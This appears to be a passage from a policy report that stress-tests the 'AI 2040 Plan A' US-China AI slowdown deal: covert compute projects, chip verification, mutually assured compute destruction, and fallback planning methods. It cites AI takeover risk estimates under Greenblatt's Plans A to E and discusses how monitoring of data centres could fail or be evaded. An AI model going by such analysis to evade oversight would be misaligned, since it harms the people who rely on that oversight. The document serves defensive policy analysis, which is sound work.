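This is much clearer than most roadmaps, but "America chooses well" covers far more than one president's decision to call Beijing. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the owners' claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A tester who rewrites the stipulation as actions by named parties gets at least four assumptions from that list. A fifth is that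 the winners of the 2032 and 2036 presidential elections keep the deal.

A reader's comment on the project's announcement adds a sixth assumption, that by about 2028 American politicians will believe that superintelligence is near and that AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China. Few of them believe this now. The reader also notes that the scenario leaves out a tempting alternative, in which the government takes over the AI companies.

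Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation" it depends on. I think rejecting the whole exercise for this reason would be too harsh, since the purpose of a backcast may be to work out what would follow if one government tried its best.

 But the scenario then tests only China's conduct, although the United States is equally able to break the deal.

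### Coordination between Washington and Beijing

Plan A's authors think China would accept an enforced tie because it shares American worries about losing control of AI and because, since it is behind, a tie is better for it than defeat. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique to which one of them replied, doubts that China will see things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The American lead may shrink, or may not be decisive, or Beijing may not realise that it is decisive until too late.

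In reply, the author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more. In general, the side that is falling behind wants the deal more. That is plausible, but both sides must be willing to sign at the same time. Friedman argues that the terms most attractive to China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The leading side gives up what it would gain by winning if it accepts an enforced tie, so it has a reason to sign only if it thinks the race itself is too dangerous. The argument that China would agree to these terms therefore depends on the stipulation that American leaders would offer them.

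The scenario may also be wrong to treat China as a single actor. A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch thread notes that the scenario does this even though it separates the interests of the president, Congress and the heads of AI companies. The deal might make ordinary Chinese people rich while reducing the power of the leaders who have to sign it. Another participant answered that without the deal, those leaders would lose the race, and perhaps their power or their lives. That would motivate them only if they expect superintelligence, and the same participant thinks they currently see AI as just an important economic and military technology.

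### No procedure for disputes

The two governments would have to keep agreeing for a decade. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while people are using it. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Under the general rule, nations ban a practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

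*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally replace this kind of bargaining with set procedures. It adds that the omission is probably hard to fix, because China and the United States would each reject a tiebreaker that favoured the other. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that they would welcome a better design. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign without a tiebreaker, since a failed negotiation could end with each side destroying the other's data centres.

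The critic's argument is stronger. The milestone "Xi agrees" hides an assumption, and the plan needs many such agreements, including one each time the ceiling rises. If the governments faced 20 serious disputes and had a 98 percent chance of settling each, they would have only about a two-thirds chance of settling them all.

One dispute would be over robots. The plan limits growth in robots and computing power to a factor of four a year so that neither country outgrows the other. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on the number of robots each country had when it signed. The review suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement.

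### Other countries

According to Astral Codex Ten, the companies that control chip production are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Other countries join as observers with little say, in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Their membership is not strictly necessary, because none of them, acting alone, can do much with AI.

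Friedman disagrees. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have something the plan needs, and would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees or money. Canada and Mongolia would have to host data centres built partly so that they could be destroyed.

The plan also weakens its own case for ignoring these countries. By 2040, countries other than the United States and China hold 45 percent of the world's computing power, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by the AI researcher Tom Davidson. They can also read all the published research. The claim that no other country matters may be true when the two powers sign the deal, but it becomes false well before the deal has achieved its purpose.

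### How large a covert project could be

AI 2040 Plan A analyzes cheating in more depth than any other kind of defection. Its supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Quantity | Estimate |
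|---|---|
| World computing power a Chinese covert project could hold, 80 percent interval | 0.1 to 1.4 percent |
| Median of that estimate | About 0.5 percent |
| World total at the start of 2029 in the scenario | About 200 million H100-equivalents |
| Covert project in the version where China cheats | About 500,000 H100-equivalents |
| Time before a covert project could produce an intelligence explosion | More than ten years |
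| Chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to | About 20 percent |

The reasoning is that computing power drives progress. About half of the declared total goes to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has about 1/200 of the declared projects' computing power. It would fall further behind as they grew. Under MIRI's treaty, any unmonitored group of more than 16 chips is a concern, while Plan A can tolerate a project about 30,000 times larger because the declared AIs are meant to stay well ahead of it.

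The last two rows of the table are compatible, because a project that would usually take more than a decade might still succeed sooner. But the 20 percent figure, from *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, is one author's overall judgement, and it is high for a plan meant to prevent an uncontrolled race. The 80 percent interval also relies on the original stipulation that the United States carries out its side competently, so it would probably be wider for an ordinary administration. The authors think an American covert project could be about as large as a Chinese one, but they have studied it less closely.

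A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that signing and then cheating would benefit China whatever happened, because the deal would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit by signing, whether or not it cheated, so the argument is a stronger reason to join than to run a covert project. Whether cheating would add enough to be worthwhile depends on the detection threshold calculated earlier.

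### What open research gives to a cheat

Publishing research helps governments see what others are doing, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates this trade-off for three policies.

| Policy | Progress that leaks to covert projects | Safety information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all training methods | 38 percent | 90 percent |
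| Selected auditors see the methods and release safety findings | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Auditors are almost completely cut off | 7 percent | 0 percent |

Plan A chooses the first policy, with the hope that publication will also slow research, since a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy. However, a podcast host reports in the launch thread that Dean accepted the counterargument that openness may attract researchers because they like to publish. Dean agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not openness. Regulators in several countries must therefore recognise dangerous research in time and stop it.

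Other readers think somebody will discover a way to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips. AI 2040 Plan A expects most progress to keep depending on large amounts of computing power, and it restricts some research. If that expectation is wrong, half a percent of the world's chips could be more than enough to build dangerous AI, and the ten-year estimate would not hold.

### What verification would check

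Inspectors would need to confirm that chips are where their owners say they are, that new chips reach licensed sites, and that each data centre does only its declared work. Researchers propose several independent layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. Some use functions built into the chips, while others use devices that record traffic between chips or sensors that measure power use. Staff interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies provide further evidence.

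Some of this technology is close to ready. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment should take one or two years to prepare. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that checks what a data centre did by rerunning its work. The pilot runs on a single rack of chips, and Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such equipment, is still developing several of the components.

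A rack is far from a system that both governments would trust with nearly all the world's AI chips. Friedman reports that the project itself rates core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the project suggests work on equipment that would restrict existing data centres to running models instead of training them. Parts of that work are in progress. The project also wants reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing private information.

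Accounting for chips gets harder as their number grows. Suppose inspectors want to rule out a covert project of one million H100-equivalents. If the world has 200 million, they must account for 99.5 percent of the total. If the total grows a hundredfold, they must account for 99.995 percent.

Lie detectors are supposed to help with this. In the scenario, they are reliable by the late 2030s, and officials who refuse a test need an excuse. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives about a 70 percent chance that they will work in time. Robots may still be a problem. The plan relies on monitoring them as well as data centres, but Harack (2025) warns in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI face severe political obstacles in sensitive areas such as weapons.

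### The authors' odds

According to Friedman, the individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives the second figure as about 50 percent. The 3 to 15 percent range rests on Friedman's report and may be out of date for one author, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed an estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

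A 48 percent chance of failure over ten years corresponds to a constant risk of about 6.3 percent a year. That is higher than the 5 percent in the earlier example, but reasonable for a deal this demanding. AI 2040 Plan A cites the short lives of past arms agreements as a reason to finish within a decade or two. Even on that schedule, a deal that started in 2030 would have only about an even chance of lasting until the handover in 2040.

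The 20 percent risk from covert projects either adds to the risk of a breakdown or partly overlaps with it. The chance of avoiding both would be about 40 percent if the two risks were independent, 30 percent if they never occurred together, and 50 percent if every successful covert project also counted as a breakdown.

*Five counterintuitive insights* also gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments follow Plan A well for ten years, compared with 20 percent if there is no slowdown. The 95 percent applies only if the deal works. If it fails half the time, and a failed deal leaves the world no better off than no slowdown, the overall chance is about 58 percent. That would still be a large improvement, but it depends on how well off the world is after a failed deal.

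### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies mainly on mutually assured compute destruction to protect against a breakdown of the deal. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so each country's data centres are within easy reach of the other. Chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and attacks the data centres, or the owner destroys them to prevent their capture. Each country then falls back on a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal.

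This resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, except that the two sides agree on the targets beforehand and put them outside both countries. Plan A places the sites near the owner's rival because the owner might try to defend more distant ones, which could start a war, or the rival might decide destroying them was too much trouble.

Davidson thinks it may fail in three ways. Inspectors may take days to detect a breach, giving the cheat time to copy its best models elsewhere. The cheat may have disabled the shutdown system or sent troops to guard its data centres. Or the other side may decide not to act, which worries Davidson most. By the 2030s the agreement has to cover chip factories and robots too, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. Carrying out the threat would then destroy most of both economies.

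China's threat is also less believable than America's. In 2040 the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent, but their shares of the cold storage are 80 and 8 percent. If the United States cheated, carrying out the threat would reduce China from a little over half of America's computing power to a tenth. A Chinese government that cared mainly about winning would probably race instead. If China cheated, the United States would improve its relative position by carrying out the threat, and that gain might also tempt it to accuse China falsely.

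*Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests the opposite temptation. China might gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its own economy came to depend less on them. In either case, a party might use the system for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. A third power would complicate the system further. If Europe had some data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy all of them alone.

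Davidson proposes overcoming hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems attack automatically when they detect a violation. Governments would then need to leave those systems switched on and trust them not to mistake a fault for a violation.

### When stored-up chips make a collapse worse

If the threat fails, the chips built during the deal, which Davidson calls dry tinder, could fuel a much faster intelligence explosion. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also know of many powerful methods that regulators had banned, and could start using them at once.

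Plan A begins in the one of the earlier example's four worlds where the powers cooperate and few companies can build frontier models. It then deliberately increases the number of such companies through open research. If relations later turned hostile, the world would be closer to the "Free-for-all" than if the deal had never existed.

*Plan A by AI 2040* answers that speed may matter less than how much people know about alignment, and that this knowledge should improve during the deal. This helps less if the deal breaks down early, because the first hundredfold increase comes before the expert-level AIs have done most of their research. If the chance of failure is 6.3 percent a year, the deal has about a 23 percent chance of failing in its first four years.

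Davidson would begin by limiting chips and allowing slow progress in methods, because governments can add chips later but will be reluctant to destroy them. In the launch thread, one Plan A author said that dismantling the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more, since there would be little declared computing power to outmatch it. Fewer chips make a breakdown safer but cheating more dangerous, so the choice depends on which is more likely. Plan A puts breakdown at 50 percent and cheating at 20, which is a reason to worry more about breakdown.

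### Reasons to stay

Friedman's broadest criticism is that verification can show whether a government has broken the deal, but cannot give it a reason to stay in it as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Other parts of the plan do offer reasons to stay, since members get rapid economic growth and a country that leaves may lose its newest data centres.

Shared fear of AI is supposed to supply the rest of the incentive to comply, but a reader in the launch thread argues that it may not help much. More fearful governments would set a lower ceiling, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. Such a small violation may add very little danger, unlike the earlier case in which a cheat runs a large risk of disaster. Another participant replies that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. That is true, but the record gives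 little reason to rely on it with something this valuable at stake.

The deal could also weaken gradually without anybody leaving. A different reader imagines a plausible case in which an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method. Academics notice that its model seems cleverer, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about bias and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time the regulator contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a crisis over it.

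The plan could also make it easier for governments to spy on their own citizens, because most AI use would run through data centres that officials can monitor. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the privacy rules are easy to remove because nothing in the arms-control deal depends on them. The author replied that other plans carry a greater risk of surveillance, and that having more companies and more public information would make abuse harder. That may be true, but neither government would punish the other for spying on its own citizens.

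### Which assumptions are exposed

| What has to happen | How the authors treat it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders seek the deal | They stipulate it openly | Exposed |
| Later presidents, Congress and the courts uphold it | They include it in the odds of failure, but the main story leaves it out | Partly exposed |
| China accepts the terms | They argue for it, mostly treating China as one actor | Partly exposed |
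| No covert project overtakes the deal | They estimate the size, speed and risk | Exposed |
| Governments settle each dispute about safety | They show them settling disputes, without a procedure | Hidden |
| Chip-making and host countries cooperate | They expect it to be easy | Mostly hidden |
| A government carries out the threat of destruction | They design the means, but say less about the motive | Partly exposed |
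| Governments keep the privacy rules | They include the rules without a way to enforce them | Mostly hidden |

AI 2040 Plan A is most thorough about things that can be counted, such as chips, and least thorough where it depends on a government continuing to make the same choice. It also treats that dependence as the larger risk, rating the deal as more likely to break down than to be defeated by a covert project. Its estimate of a 50 percent failure rate is unusually candid but does not show which government would leave or why.

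Even the explicit assumptions can get lost when other people repeat the plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expects most people to know it only as a few sentences: slow down AI, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it, and still reach superintelligence by 2040. That summary leaves out that American leaders have to choose well throughout, and that Plan A gives the deal only about an even chance of lasting ten years.

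## How to revise a roadmap so that it survives defection

After testing a roadmap, the planner has a list of weak assumptions and must decide what to do about each one. Some repairs keep the plan as it is and prepare people for an assumption to fail. Others change the terms of the agreement so that defectors gain less or do less damage.

### Signposts, shaping actions and hedges

The last three steps of RAND's assumption-based planning deal with assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Planners choose signposts, which are observable events that show whether an assumption is holding or failing. They take shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails. In Dewar and colleagues' picnic example, moving the barbecue under the eaves is a hedge because it saves the food if it rains but does nothing to prevent the rain.

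A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. In the 1980s, Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European governments had informally limited the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35 percent, and Shell's planners worried that better relations would end the limit and let in cheap Soviet gas. They identified people who might lead a reforming Soviet government, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The appointment was a good signpost because a government would not choose a senior adviser just to mislead an oil company. However, the story comes from a strategist's book about successful planning, and such books include fewer examples of signposts that misled planners.

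Cooperation is harder to monitor than technology. At a workshop for the US Army, participants easily found signposts for the spread of weapons that could defeat American missiles, such as demonstrations and deliveries. They found no single event that would clearly show the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's peacekeeper. Dewar and colleagues would not consider it conclusive even if the UN stepped into three of the next four conflicts. Shaping actions were also harder to find for the peacekeeping case, because the Army had so little control over it. People planning for safe AI have similarly little control over whether governments cooperate. For example, a research institute that helps to build inspection equipment cannot make Beijing admit inspectors.

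Planners can't pursue every hedge at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a test for choosing which to start now. If there will be a warning that the assumption is failing, an action can wait as long as the warning would come early enough to complete it. If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if it would still help when begun after the failure. Planners should consider starting every other action now. For example, a government can expel inspectors overnight, but training intelligence analysts to watch data centres from outside may take years, so the training has to begin before any expulsion. Drafting a sanctions order can wait because it takes officials only a few weeks.

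### Deciding in advance when to switch

Signposts are of little use if nobody has agreed what to do when one appears. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a way to settle this beforehand. Each action has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date depends on how the world develops, so planners estimate it in many scenarios. They then draw a diagram, like a metro map, showing which actions could follow each action. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the planner changes course.

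Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that supplies fresh water and has to drain into a rising sea. The existing policy would probably be adequate for about 30 years, and small improvements would add about ten. After that, the government could raise the lake and its dikes, or keep the level and install large pumps. A higher lake would also store water for droughts, so choosing the pumps would close off that option. They call this a first, tentative test with many simplifications, so it shows how the method works but not whether plans made with it do better.

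MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips would also work only for a time. Inspectors would have to lower it from 16 chips as training methods improved. Suppose they cannot reliably find clusters of fewer than four chips, and governments would need a year to agree on a replacement for the limit. The trigger for starting work on that replacement then has to come a year before the limit reaches four.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Limit reaches four chips after | Trigger, one year earlier |
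|---|---|---|
| One-third | 41 months | When the limit reaches 6 chips |
| One-half | 24 months | When the limit reaches 8 chips |
| Two-thirds | 15 months | When the limit reaches 12 chips |

A planner who does not know the rate should start the talks at 12 chips to be safe. In the fastest case, this would be only three months after the treaty began, so it would be wiser to negotiate the replacement along with the treaty.

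The Dutch method carries over imperfectly because a government, unlike the sea, can learn what the trigger is and cheat to just below it. Keeping the trigger secret would prevent this, but a secret trigger cannot deter anyone. One compromise is to publish what kinds of evidence count and what will follow, but keep some of the detection methods private.

### Minimum participation and conditional promises

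Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only once enough states have joined. In the earlier example of twenty states, each participant gave up 10 units and provided 3 to every state. The stable treaty had four members and produced 200 of a possible 1,000 units. Now suppose the treaty requires at least twelve members to take effect. With twelve, each member gets 36 − 10 = 26 units, and the total for all twenty states rises to 600. If one of the twelve left, the treaty would lapse and that state would get nothing, so it stays.

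But the clause works only if the remaining eleven members would really stop. They would still get 23 each by carrying on, so they might waive the clause. A state that expects a waiver can leave and get 33.

The planner also has to choose whether the clause requires a certain number of members or names particular countries. A ban on superintelligence needs particular countries, so the clause should name at least the United States and China. But a long list gives many countries a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and had still not taken effect nearly 30 years later.

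A conditional commitment applies the same idea to conduct, with one party promising restraint for as long as the others practise it. In the earlier assurance game, a country gained 10 by restraining if its rival restrained too and lost 20 if the rival raced, so it needed to be two-thirds confident that the rival would restrain. If it can see the rival racing and switch after losing only 5, it needs to be only one-third confident. The promise is therefore more useful when detection is fast. Companies can make such promises too, and a conditional promise is more believable than an unconditional pledge of the kind Anthropic dropped in 2026. The disadvantage is that one false alarm can release everybody from their promises. A good condition therefore specifies what counts as evidence of a breach and gives the accused party a short time to explain.

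### Building up in stages

Governments can also begin with small obligations and add larger ones as each side meets the earlier ones. Scher and colleagues include a staged version of MIRI's draft treaty that moves from present conditions to the full agreement. They intend the full text as an end goal because they do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

The full treaty also allows gradual change. The United States and China start as the only members of its Executive Council and can admit other powerful states later. Inspectors begin with continuous physical access to the chips. As engineers develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips, inspectors can visit less often and allow more kinds of use.

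Introducing an agreement in stages limits what each side can lose if the other cheats. Suppose a government would lose 20 units if its rival cheated on the whole agreement. If the two sides introduce it in four equal steps, the government loses about 5 if its rival cheats at the first step, and the rival gives up whatever it would have gained from the other three. At the last step, the rival has no later gains to give up. If the most valuable prize becomes available only then, earlier cooperation is weak evidence that the rival will cooperate again.

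Going slowly is also risky. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread, supply bottlenecks may loosen and AI may speed up its own development before an agreement is in place. A staged plan therefore needs a date for each step and should start with the steps that make later checks possible, such as tracking new chips.

### Making it costly to stay out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a model to test penalties on free riders. Club members keep their carbon price at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model has 15 countries and regions, each of which joins only if it benefits from joining. Nordhaus ran it with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 percent.

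With no tariff, nobody joined at any carbon price. The other results depended on how much the club asked of its members.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3 percent achieves all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3 percent achieves all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5 percent achieves nearly all of them |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10 percent does not bring in every region |

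Nordhaus shows how the tariff changes the United States' incentive to join when other rich countries have joined at a price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it can then charge the remaining outsiders. The tariff therefore benefits the countries that impose it, whereas many sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets.

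At $100 a tonne, cutting emissions costs so much that most countries prefer to pay the tariff. The club then stays small, so the tariff applies to little of an outsider's trade and gives it even less reason to join. This fits the earlier argument that deep treaties need stronger punishment. A ban on frontier AI would be a far greater sacrifice for the United States or China than a moderate carbon price, and neither would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a small tariff. Penalties of this size are better suited to countries with little AI industry, which might otherwise host data centres for a company escaping the rules. Losing access to chips or cloud computing could matter more to these countries than any tariff.

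Nordhaus's model also assumes that governments will cooperate by amending trade rules to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. China or the United States might retaliate anyway, and then the penalty would cost the members money too.

A powerful opponent can also stop a scheme before it begins. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft that would put a price on ships' emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption that October (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). Talks ended on 4 December 2026 with only an outline for a new text. The rules would now start in 2029, two years late, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). The agency's head defended the decision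 not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write the detailed rules and set up verification. That may be right, but not forcing a vote lets opponents decide how fast the scheme moves, so a club has to be able to start with the countries that want it.

### Steps that need little trust

Rivals can do some useful safety research together before they trust each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research by the harm that cooperation could do. Joint work might advance dangerous AI in general or help one rival catch up. It might also reveal secrets or let a participant hide a back door in shared software. For instance, tests of a model's ability to help build biological or nuclear weapons can expose sensitive knowledge about those weapons.

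Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. They assess each area's risks but not its benefits, so a suitable area may not be the most useful. Verification is still attractive to a planner, because nearly every agreement in this field will need it.

American and Chinese engineers could together test a device that detects tampering with a chip, without either government promising to limit anything. This kind of cooperation has Cold War precedents. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, which helped later arms control talks. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and the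 United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them.

### A ladder of fallbacks

A roadmap can also include other routes to safety in case the agreement fails altogether. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* considers Google's April 2025 safety plan the best from any leading company, but criticises it for depending on at least eight conditions that must all hold. It recommends adding alternative conditions, only one of which has to hold.

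*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks alternative plans by how much political will they need. Each plan gives safety researchers a different lead time, meaning the time they can spend making AI safe before competition forces developers to move ahead. The last column of the table applies this report's test to each plan.

| Plan | What happens | Lead time | What it still takes for granted |
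|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments agree internationally to slow AI down | About 10 years | They sign, comply and keep the agreement through changes of leadership |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years | Companies obey, and rivals neither steal the models nor attack the project |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | Managers and investors accept the delay, and competitors really are behind |
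| D | A small team inside a company does what it can | Little or none | Managers leave the team its staff and computing power, and act on its findings |
| E | Almost nobody at the company works on the problem | None | Outsiders can still persuade somebody with power |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, and advised people to work mainly on Plans C and D. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post whose author runs an AI policy think tank, reports newer estimates from Greenblatt of about 19 percent for Plan A and 45 percent for Plan D. These are one researcher's judgements, and the estimate for Plan A nearly tripled in less than a year, so the order of the plans is more dependable than the numbers.

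Even Plan D needs cooperation, but from a manager rather than a foreign government. A manager's cooperation is usually easier to get, though a manager under commercial pressure can quickly withdraw it.

Falling back from one plan to the next may also be harder than the table suggests. Under the AI Futures Project's version of Plan A, companies publish their training methods. If that agreement collapsed, perhaps no company or country would have the lead that Plans B and C depend on, and there would be far more chips in the world. A planner who wants Plan B as a fallback has to consider, while designing Plan A, how much of a lead would remain if A collapsed.

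### One milestone worked through

One example milestone is "By 2029 the United States and China inspect each other's data centres." The main story of *AI 2040* depends on an agreement between the two countries by about then. The milestone combines two assumptions, that inspections begin and that they continue, so the table has a row for each. The table is for an American planner, and a Chinese planner would choose different fallbacks.

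| Actor | Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Fallback | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese governments | Each admits the other's inspectors to every large AI data centre by 31 December 2029 | Each completes a trial inspection of one working data centre | No trial by 31 December 2027 | Plan B: the US tracks chip sales with allied suppliers, watches Chinese sites from outside and reserves its own lead for safety work | Bargaining with allies, lost chip sales and less certainty about China |
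| US and Chinese governments, including their successors | Each keeps admitting inspectors every month | A visit goes ahead or a government cancels it | Three cancellations in a row | The other side relies on satellites, power data and informants, and chip suppliers stop sales to the government that cancelled | Paying for intelligence work that duplicates the inspections |

The first trigger date is the end of 2027. The monitoring equipment may take up to two years to prepare, so a government that wants it by the end of 2029 has to order it by then. Engineers need to have tried it in a real data centre by the same date. The American election of November 2028 falls between the trigger and the deadline, which is another reason not to let the trigger date slip.

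A trial inspection is a useful signpost because a government has to give up some secrecy to allow it. A statement promising "dialogue", like the one on nuclear weapons from Shenzhen in November 2026, would be a poor signpost because it requires no such concession. If the trigger is missed, the planner stops counting on the talks and starts funding the fallback, without abandoning the talks or withdrawing the offer.

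The second trigger trades false alarms against delay. Suppose a government has an innocent reason, such as a safety fault, to cancel one monthly visit in ten, independently of the others. If a single cancellation set off the fallback, there would be a false alarm in 72 percent of years. Requiring two cancellations in a row would cut that to about 10 percent, and three in a row to about 1 percent. But waiting for three gives a cheat roughly three months without inspectors. If a hidden project could do serious harm in that time, the planner should use two, or keep three and add a second signpost, such as an unexplained rise in power use.

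None of the fallbacks needs help from the government that has just defected. A fallback such as "the parties hold emergency talks" would need that help, and the government that expelled the inspectors may not come.

### Whether planning for defection makes it likelier

A critic might say that preparing for defection is self-defeating. A government that sees its partner preparing for betrayal may conclude that the partner intends to cheat, and prepare in turn. Working on fallbacks also takes time away from the plan that would do the most good.

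The assurance game shows when the worry about distrust is justified. With the same payoffs as before, a government needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will restrain before it will do the same, so a government that is only 60 percent confident will race. A hedge that halves the loss from restraining alone lowers the threshold to one-half, and the same government will now restrain. But if the rival interprets the hedge as preparation to race, it becomes less likely to restrain. If the first government's confidence falls to 40 percent as a result, both will race despite the hedge.

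The effect therefore depends on how the hedge looks to the other side. A secret reserve of chips protects a government if the other side cheats, but a government that planned to cheat would want one too, so here the critic is right. Satellites, trained inspectors and research on detection reduce the damage from betrayal without helping anyone build superintelligence. Governments can disclose these openly and write them into the agreement, so the other side is unlikely to take them as an insult. The two countries that ran the Joint Verification Experiment had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, and neither had to pretend to trust the other. The critic's case is even weaker in a prisoner's dilemma, because distrust is not what tempts each side to cheat.

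The complaint about wasted effort depends on how easily effort can change political will. *The current bottleneck is political will* objects that Greenblatt's ladder treats political will as fixed when people can raise it. As evidence that political will can change, the post counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed highly capable AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But it puts only about three of them at its most committed level. The post also discloses that its author has an interest in the conclusion.

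Suppose that Plan A has a 10 percent chance of happening and that the world otherwise gets Plan D. With Greenblatt's newer figures, the risk of takeover is 26 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D. Work that makes Plan D one point safer lowers the overall risk by 0.9 points, because Plan D has a 90 percent chance of happening. To match that, the same effort spent on politics would have to raise the chance of Plan A by about 3.5 points, or by about 2.4 points with the original estimate of a 7 percent takeover risk under Plan A.

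In an ordinary year, few campaigns could move a superpower agreement that far, so the fallback is the better use of effort. After a frightening accident, when leaders are looking for something to sign, a small group with a finished draft might manage it, and the critic would be right to want everyone working on Plan A. Much of the effort can't move between the two anyway, because an engineer who builds safeguards inside an AI company may be of little use in a ministry, and a former diplomat can't do the engineer's job.
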